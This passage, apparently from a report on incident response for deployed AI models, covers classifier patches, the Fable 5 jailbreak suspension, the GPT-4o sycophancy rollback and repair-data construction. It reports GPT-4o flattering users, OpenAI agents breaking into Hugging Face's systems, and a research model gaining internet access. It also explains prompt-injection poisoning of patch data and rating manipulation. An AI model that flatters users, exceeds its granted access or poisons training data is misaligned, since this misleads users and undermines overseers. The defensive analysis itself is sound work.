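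The closest thing to a field test comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose classifier protects other companies' AI services. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process that the company has used since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours and check them in three, and training the classifier takes another six. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a further round of reinforcement learning, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's older manual process. In two months the new process dealt with 14 of 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not write good training data.

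Half of the new training examples are harmless, and some deliberately resemble the threat, such as requests for help discouraging gambling. The update raised the share of harmful gambling requests that Sangfor's classifier caught from 43% to 99%, and cut the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged from 18% to 1.5%. The old classifier was too strict on role-play, flagging two-thirds of harmless requests, and the update reduced this to under 2%. A patch can therefore reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, at least when the old classifier was very poor at the task. These tests used requests close to each threat, but if the 1.5% rate applied to all of the million daily requests in the earlier example, the classifier would block 15,000 harmless ones.

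Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats. It never began to adapt to two kinds of misinformation, because the requests were in ordinary language and looked familiar. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat before training starts, partly to keep attackers from feeding in false examples. All of these figures come from the company and its university partners, and nobody outside those groups has checked them.

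### The Fable 5 classifier and its safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 deliberately block more than dangerous requests. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may reach only material in this margin, while a universal jailbreak would get past the whole margin. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any of the company's earlier models, and Anthropic judged that the Amazon researchers' technique had achieved only a minor breach.

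The classifier that Anthropic trained in response blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this is little evidence of how well it would block others. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not say how many extra false alarms the classifier causes in coding.

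Anthropic later loosened its restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because users may now search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The next version therefore permitted much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get in June. Because the 60% partly reflects this policy change, it overstates how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

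The same thing happened on a larger scale in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. By 7 August, two months after launch, the company's tests showed about 85% fewer blocks on biology questions. Users can now ask about lab results and symptoms, but the classifier still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

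A provider in an emergency can work in the same order, blocking broadly on the first day and restoring harmless uses as the classifier improves. It may never restore them, though, because a successful attack attracts far more attention than thousands of blocked programmers.

### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when it reroutes a blocked request to another model. In June these requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August those on biology went to the newer Opus 5. Rerouting makes false alarms much less disruptive. In the example of a million daily requests, the 1,000 harmless users would get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. A provider can start rerouting immediately if it already runs both models.

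Rerouting requests to a weaker model contains the harm only if that model cannot do the same damage. This was not the case for the Amazon technique, since Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Rerouting would still keep an attacker away from anything that only Fable 5 can do, which was the danger Anthropic cared about. Preventing harm that Opus 4.8 can also do depends on that model's own safeguards.

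A provider can also weaken the model's answers without telling the user. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic announced hidden limits on using it to develop competing AI models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 still answers these requests, but Anthropic makes it less effective, for example by altering the prompt or using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

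Restricting the service secretly makes it harder for an attacker to work out which wording avoids a refusal, because the attacker never sees one. But a harmless user restricted by mistake gets poor work without knowing why and has no reason to complain, so the provider loses the complaints that would help it correct the mistake.

### Removing a tool or feature

Turning off web browsing stops any prompt injection that arrives through a web page, without anyone having to recognise the malicious text, but it also means that nobody can browse. Providers often try to keep a feature and block only its abuse, as xAI did in January 2026 with Grok's image editing.

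Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, or show them in sexually suggestive ways, according to The Washington Times (2026). California's attorney general began an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or opened their own inquiries, LexisNexis reports. xAI restricted image generation and editing in early January, then on 14 January announced a broader block, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

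The announcement contained three measures. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Only paying subscribers could use that account to create or edit images, which DW describes as a way to prevent anonymous abuse. X would also use geoblocking to stop people from generating such images in places where they were illegal. X also promised to remove posts that showed nudity without consent or the sexual abuse of children, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This was necessary because blocking new images does not remove those already in circulation.

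The editing block applied to Grok within X but not to the separate Grok app, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. On the evening of the announcement, reporters could still make revealing images of a person using the app and a free account, according to TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026). X later said it would extend geoblocking to the app. That still left the app unrestricted in countries without a law against such images, and users elsewhere can disguise their location. Switching off image editing in every product would have closed these gaps, but it would also have blocked every harmless edit.

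### Limiting access to verified users

In the broadest restriction, the provider limits the model, or its help with a whole subject, to people it has checked. Anthropic already handled Mythos 5 this way, and it has since set up a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives biology professionals models with looser safeguards in their field. Such a programme may be the only way for a virologist to use the strongest models for work if Fable 5 sends their questions to a weaker model.

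Verifying users takes time, so a provider can quickly restrict access to verified users only if it has built the system beforehand and knows what it will need to check. A payment card means that a user can probably be traced, but it doesn't show what they intend to do. Researchers at small or unfamiliar institutions may have trouble proving that they are legitimate. An attacker who steals a verified account also gets the owner's access.

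Verification can also let some customers regain access sooner. After the June suspension, the US government approved a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Anthropic. Fable 5's unverified users had to wait until 1 July.

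## Rolling back or suspending a model

Filters, account blocks and feature switches work when a provider can separate the dangerous uses of a model from the rest. When it can't, the provider can roll the model back or suspend it altogether. GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary conversations, so there was no particular kind of request to block. A universal jailbreak may get past every filter the provider has and leave no time to train a new one. Anthropic had to exclude some users from Fable 5 but could not tell who they were.

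### How rollback and suspension differ

Suspending a model is easier than rolling it back, because engineers only have to stop passing requests to it. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 pm on the day of the government's order, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. In a rollback, the earlier version has to work with anything that has changed since it was replaced, such as new tools or a new format for users' saved memories. Some users still get the faulty version while engineers move the traffic across, so the provider may need a quicker interim measure, such as the edit OpenAI made to GPT-4o's system prompt.

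After a rollback, everyone still has a working model and loses only what the update had improved. A suspension takes the model away from everyone, including people doing valuable work with it. Mythos 5's users, for instance, were looking for flaws in their own software to repair. The loss is smaller if the provider has other models. Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8, though software built around one model may work less well with another. Rollback isn't always possible, however, because a new model may have no earlier version.

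Rolling back or suspending a model can destroy evidence. Investigators need the faulty version to reproduce the failure, so engineers should store it with its system prompt and filters instead of overwriting it. Conversation logs also expire. Anthropic requires customers' Fable 5 data to be retained for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The model was back 22 days after its launch, when even the oldest records were still within that period. In a six-week suspension, records could have been lost before the model returned unless staff had set them aside. Withdrawing a model also prevents investigators from collecting new examples and watching how attackers change their technique.

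A rollback can end the emergency by itself. Once staff have checked that the old version doesn't have the same fault, normal service resumes and engineers can take weeks to repair the update. After a suspension, customers can't use the model until the provider has a working repair or safeguard, so the provider is under much more pressure to finish quickly.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The April 2025 update was one of several that OpenAI had made to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. For such updates, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. This update included changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and data, and OpenAI also wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

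OpenAI had run four kinds of check before release. Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Safety tests could block a release, but they looked mostly for harm caused by malicious users. An A/B test compared the new model with the current one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the new model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

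The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this fault. OpenAI judges these tests partly by the same kind of user ratings used to train the update, so any flattery rewarded in training would also do well in the test. The only evidence that did not depend on such ratings or on the automated tests was the unease of a few testers, who disliked how the update felt. OpenAI released the update, which had good test results, despite their unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

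The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching how people used it and reading their feedback. They recognised the problem on Sunday, edited the prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. Users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days, the last one or two of them with the edited prompt. The delay came mostly from recognising the problem, after which staff acted within hours.

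OpenAI explained the cause in two posts. In the first, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In the second, published on 2 May, it said that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

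In reinforcement learning, an answer's score can combine several reward signals, each with its own weight, so adding a new one can change which answer wins even if nobody alters the others. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. These numbers are invented:

- With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 and the flattering one 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0.
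- With 60% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 and the flattering one 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0.

In the second case, training makes flattery more likely, although the main signal still rewards honesty over flattery. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company published no results from retraining the model with individual changes removed, so the explanation is weaker evidence than xAI's ablations of Grok's prompt.

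OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said it would now announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In the first post, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities.

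OpenAI did add the tests, and the safety report it published with GPT-5 in August 2025 includes results on sycophancy. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches, because companies seldom announce updates they decide not to release. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT that same month, but so many people complained about losing the older model that OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

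### The suspension of Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic said at launch that somebody probably would. A source close to the company told Axios that the US government knew about the planned release and did not object.

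Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. The government learned of it almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

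Accounts of the Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and mentioned a national security threat without giving details. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models running until a formal order arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order required the company to get a licence before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national.

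Americans could legally have kept using both models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States, and the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it blocked access for everyone.

Talks lasted more than two weeks. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June and that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible at present. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved users return to Mythos 5. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. Fable 5 stayed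 offline until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained its new classifier by then.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon after. Within days, some users complained that it had become worse, saying it restricted coding more and blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

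### The dispute over the order

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Unnamed officials also cited Anthropic's conduct as a reason, and one spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. People close to Anthropic say the company never refused to fix anything and wasn't given enough detail to know what to fix.

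The Commerce Department said more in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, appeared before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, adding that it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said that it did not need their review. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Anthropic reports that CAISI praised the safeguards, which makes it harder to understand what the evaluation found. Without a published assessment from CAISI, outsiders cannot tell how the two accounts fit together.

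Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so in its view the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

The main disagreement was over what the bypass gave an attacker. Officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. Anthropic replied that weaker models had matched Fable 5's results in its tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had tested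 their technique on publicly known flaws and on flaws they had deliberately put into code. They had not reported any new vulnerabilities in real software.

This is good evidence that the results in the report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because tasks that less capable models can also do don't show whether the bypass would have worked on something only Mythos can do. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, any way past Fable 5's safeguards is worrying, regardless of how the people who first found it used it. The two sides could have settled the question by trying the technique on much harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither side has published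 such a test.

More than 80 security specialists sided with Anthropic and asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. Led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, they described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. In their view, the jailbreak allowed only a security review of code, which defenders need. Moussouris agreed and said that blocking the technique would make models less useful for finding bugs and testing fixes. Her warning proved partly correct, as the new classifier raised more false alarms during coding.

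Lawyers objected on different grounds. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The government did not publish the order, and Just Security could only infer its legal basis from press reports. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, what criteria would determine when access returned, and who would decide.

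*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. Even a short suspension can therefore do lasting harm, because customers learn that they may lose the model again without warning.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped using some of its most capable models several times in 2026 after they acted in ways it had not authorised. These pauses affected OpenAI's own research and training but not its service to ordinary customers. They are still useful for comparison because OpenAI published more about its conditions for resuming than the US government did about Fable 5.

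OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after staff saw kinds of failure during limited internal use that existing tests had not covered. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company used the failures to write new tests and improve the model's training. It also added monitoring that examines whole sequences of actions, and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

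A larger pause followed in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each remaining job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some training stopped for two weeks. The largest training run restarted only on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's account of the path to its Astra model. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products had continued. Examining jobs individually let OpenAI resume the safer work first, much as the US government let Mythos 5 return to approved users before Fable 5 returned to the public.

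The third pause came in September, after a research model briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the incident to 2 September. An 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September, so either OpenAI waited more than two weeks after the incident to pause or the 2 September date is wrong.

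Before resuming training of frontier models, OpenAI barred internet access during training. It also had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its defences, repaired what they found, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also decided for itself that it was ready to resume.

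### Deciding when to restore service

US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report carried by Fortune (2026). Such a condition is hard to satisfy because the provider can't tell when it has done enough. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns even after Lutnick approved the first return. The demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass was clear, but it would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely if every model can be jailbroken.

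A more workable condition specifies the failure and a measurable limit on it. For a jailbreak, the provider might have to block the reported technique and its obvious variants in a fixed share of attempts, with outside testers checking the result. For a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, staff need a test that the withdrawn version fails and the new one passes. Without one, they can't tell whether a later update has brought the fault back. Passing GPT-4o's pre-release tests a second time would have shown very little, because the results had all looked good the first time.

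The provider should also be able to withdraw the model again. It needs to keep the previous version or the suspension switch ready, watch closely for the original failure after the return, and decide in advance how much of it would justify another withdrawal. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments to the government. A provider can reduce the risk further by starting with a small group of users, as long as that group is likely to run into the problem. Mythos 5's approved users were mostly defenders, so restoring their access revealed little about what attackers would do with Fable 5.

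A long suspension deprives harmless users of the model, while attackers can switch to any available model that is at least as dangerous. It is most justified when the suspended model can do serious harm that no other available model can, and when nobody yet understands how the safeguard failed.

### Models that a provider cannot recall

A rollback may not reach every user, even when the provider runs the model on its own machines. Developers often build products on a dated version of a model to keep its behaviour the same. If that version is the faulty one, changing the default won't protect their customers, so the provider has to withdraw the dated version as well. Products that relied on it may then break, because developers wrote their prompts and tests for that version. A warning period would give developers time to adapt, but it would also keep the faulty version in use for longer.

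On a phone or laptop, the old model keeps running until the device goes online and installs a replacement. The provider could disable the model unless the device has recently contacted a server, but engineers have to build in this check before an emergency. It would also shut out people who chose an on-device model because they often work offline, and someone with full control of the device may be able to remove the check.

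Nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded its published weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that in practice there is then no way to contain the model's spread. The developer can take down the download page, publish a repaired version and warn users. Companies that host the model can switch to the repaired version, which protects their users. But copies already downloaded still work, and an attacker has good reason to keep an unrepaired one.

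While Fable 5 was offline, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with published weights, could still have used it to produce the attack code from the Amazon report.

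## Finding the cause and building the repair data

Restricting or withdrawing a model gives engineers time to find out why it failed. Before they change the weights, they should check whether the fault lies elsewhere in the service.

### Varying one part at a time

Engineers take the prompts that reproduce the failure and run each one many times on a private copy of the full service. Then they change one part of the service copy, run the same prompts again and compare the failure rates. They might restore last month's system prompt, switch off the classifier, replace a live web page with a harmless saved one, or use an earlier model with the same prompt and tools.

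Suppose an agent sends out private files in 40 of 100 runs. It does so in 38 runs with the old system prompt and 41 with the old model, differences small enough to be chance. It never does so when the page it reads is replaced with a harmless one. The instructions therefore came from the page, and both models are about equally likely to obey them.

The main model's own refusals and the classifier usually work together, so switching off the classifier shows what the model does alone. It may produce the harmful answer almost every time, or it may refuse so often that the classifier rarely has anything to catch. If the complaint is over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), the same test shows whether the model or the classifier is refusing.

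Changing one part at a time can miss faults caused by several changes together, such as the one in the GPT-4o update. Engineers can look for these faults by restoring the whole earlier service and adding the changes back one after another.

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes outside the models themselves. Staff had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, leaving it without a record of why it had done things. A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers, which made the code worse. Engineers confirmed the effect of that line by removing lines from the prompt and running more tests than they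 had before release. One test showed a 3% drop.

The changes reached different users on different dates, so they looked like a vague, general decline. Staff could not reproduce the deletion bug at first, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most of their sessions. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. These faults affected quality rather than security, but a security team testing an internal version could miss a jailbreak in the same way.

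The opposite mistake is to blame a system prompt for something that training put into the weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Staff later found that "Nerdy", an optional personality with its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, the habit had grown by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so removing the prompt would not have been enough.

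OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so as a stopgap, staff added an instruction to its prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Test result | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The failure stops with the earlier system prompt | A prompt edit | Restore the old prompt and test the new lines separately |
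| The failure stops when harmless text replaces a tool's output | Hidden instructions or bad search results | Narrow the agent's permissions and screen what it reads; fine-tune if it often obeys such text |
| The same model behaves normally in another product with similar safeguards | A setting or a software bug | Correct the software |
| Harmless requests get answers once the classifier is off | An overly strict classifier | Retrain the classifier with more harmless examples |
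| The new model fails but the old one doesn't, with everything else equal | The update's data or rewards | Roll back, correct the training and repeat it |
| Every version fails, whatever the system prompt | An old weakness in the weights | Block the technique with a classifier, then fine-tune |
| The failure appears only with a particular phrase | Possibly a backdoor | Look for the phrase in the training data, then fine-tune to remove the behaviour |

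The cause doesn't always determine the repair. For instance, xAI edited Grok 4's prompt to deal with jokes that had come in through web search. Fine-tuning makes most sense when the weakness is in the weights, many different wordings can trigger it, and a classifier would miss too many of them or block too much harmless work.

### From logged failures to a training set

*Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) describes this work in detail. Their team at Virginia Tech trained a coding model for an Amazon competition in which other teams attacked it. The model had to refuse malicious requests and avoid writing insecure code for honest users. It came second in one tournament and first in the next, though these rankings reflect the whole process rather than any single step.

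A jailbreak copied from a forum may appear hundreds of times in the logs, and a model trained on every copy will mostly learn to recognise that text. Copies can also end up in both the training and the test data, which makes the patch look better than it is. To find reworded copies, engineers convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compare the lists. When Zeng's team generated new examples, it kept only those whose average similarity to others in their category was below 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. A near-copy of one example can still pass this test if the others are different enough, so it is safer to check the closest match as well.

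Engineers next group the failures by attack method so that common methods don't crowd out rare ones. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to break each successful attack on their model into three "skills", then sorted the resulting 983 skills into seven groups, including deceptive wording and gradual escalation. Engineers should set aside whole methods for testing before anyone writes variants of the attacks. If they instead divide the variants at random, nearly every test item will closely resemble something in the training data. The patched model could then pass by recognising familiar attacks, without showing how it handles new ones.

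The repair data needs harmful variants of each remaining failure, such as rewordings, translations and requests with a different target. Otherwise, the patch may block only the wording in the log. For each failed conversation, Zeng's team generated three new conversations, each combining one skill from the original with two from other groups.

The set also needs harmless neighbours, which are requests that look like the attack but that the model should answer. Without them, a model that sees the word "ransomware" only in requests it should refuse may learn to refuse any request containing the word. Zeng and colleagues made harmless neighbours by changing harmful requests as little as possible. For example, they turned a request for ransomware into a request to explain how ransomware attacks work and how to limit the risk. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests finished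 patches with similar harmful variants and harmless neighbours.

Every item then gets the answer the model should have given. A harmful request usually gets a refusal or a safe alternative. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one needs a full answer, because a vague one would train the model to be evasive. Zeng's team ran a security scanner on the code in its answers and had a language model rewrite the faulty parts until the scanner found nothing. Any flaw the scanner misses enters the training set as an example of good code. Answers written by a model can also pass on its habits, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the example answers for GPT-5.5.

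People need to check the labels as well. Canesse and colleagues found that an automatic classifier's labels matched human judgements 92.6% of the time. At that rate, about 67 items in a set of 900 would have the wrong label. The model would then learn to refuse harmless requests marked as harmful and to comply with attacks marked as harmless.

Finally, engineers mix in replay data, ordinary examples that help the model keep its other abilities. Without it, the model trains on little except attacks and may get worse at everything else. Of the 117,308 items in Zeng and colleagues' set, 55,374 were ordinary coding tasks or corrections for over-refusal. They started with a model that had no safeguards, so they needed a larger share of security data than a patch normally would.

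### An invented repair set

After removing duplicates, a provider has 40 confirmed failures of a coding model. Thirty involve role-play, unfinished programs or gradual escalation, and engineers use these for training. The other ten involve ciphers or requests split across several files, and engineers keep both methods for testing.

- Harmful requests: 30 failures × 20 forms = 600
- Harmless neighbours: 30 failures × 10 = 300
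- Replay items: 5,400
- Total: 6,300, of which the repair portion is 900, or about 14%

With the neighbours included, the model answers one in three requests in the repair portion instead of refusing them all. The 600 harmful items come from only 30 failures, so writing 40 forms of each failure would double the number of items without adding any new attacks. The 14% is not known to be the best proportion, and engineers would normally try several.

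If the patched model resists the three training methods but still fails on ciphers and split requests, it has learned to block those techniques rather than the harmful requests behind them. Testing on two held-out methods gives only a rough idea of how the model would handle another unseen method.

### China's rules for safety annotation

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 distinguishes functional annotation, which helps a model learn tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. Providers must write separate rules for the two. They may check functional data by sampling each batch, but at least one reviewer must approve every safety item, and nobody may review their own work.

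Under these rules, the 900 repair items in the example would probably count as safety data and most of the replay items as functional data. Reviewing the repair items at three minutes each would take 45 hours, a day's work for six people, which is manageable even in an emergency.

Providers "should" also store safety annotation data separately, though the standard's assessment guide makes this optional. Separate storage is still worthwhile because the file contains working attacks and would show an attacker what the patch covers.

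The standard covers testing in less detail. Section 5.1 suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model, then testing it again. It does not require providers to keep some questions out of training, so a model could pass the second test because it had learned the answers to the first.

### Using people's conversations

Under the standard, a provider "should" have records of users' authorisation before training on what they have typed, but the assessment guide is stricter. Under the guide, assessors check at least 10% of these inputs, or 1,000 items, and fail the provider if any record is missing. Users must have a convenient way to opt out, for example within four clicks of the main screen. Using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal basis, and sensitive information requires separate consent. The standard's translators say it is unclear how enforceable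 the stricter rules are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

Consent is a problem in an emergency because the most useful conversations may come from people who never agreed to their use in training. Attackers can opt out too. In a prompt injection, the log may contain the victim's emails, including messages from people who have never used the service. Engineers can study the conversation to understand the technique, then write new examples from scratch, though it's unclear under the standard whether these would still count as user input. They should at least remove names, passwords and other private details before writing variants. Otherwise one person's details could appear in all 20 variants, and the repetition would make the model more likely to memorise them.

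### Planted reports and ratings

Attackers can also supply the training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked Peng and colleagues' method for patching classifiers, in which a language model writes imitations of each reported jailbreak. They hid a prompt injection in some reports, which caused the language model to produce mislabelled training examples. Planting 18 reports was enough to corrupt about 1% of a 6,000-item training set.

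In one version of the attack, the retrained classifier blocked up to 100% of a kind of harmless request chosen by the attacker. For questions about professional law, it blocked 98%. In another version, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that included a theme the attacker had chosen. In the invented repair set, three planted failures with 20 forms each would make up 60 of the 6,300 items, also about 1%. But Huang and colleagues tested classifiers, so their results don't show how much damage the same share would do to a main model.

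In tests of two defences, a model that inspected incoming reports missed about 10% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. Having a model trained to resist prompt injection write the imitations worked better, cutting the share of blocked law questions from 98% to zero. But the attack text was fixed in advance, and an attacker who could adapt it might get past that model too.

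Confirming that a report is genuine doesn't solve the problem, because the planted reports also contained working jailbreaks. A human check like Sangfor's would miss the mislabelled items because it comes before language models write the training examples. China's rule that a person must approve every safety item could catch many of them, since a careful reviewer should notice an ordinary legal question marked as a jailbreak.

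Attackers can also corrupt a model through the ratings users give its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who could only send prompts and vote on the answers. They trained a small open model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from this user. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose false claims about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. In open-ended programming tasks, it wrote a particular security flaw into 60% of its solutions. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

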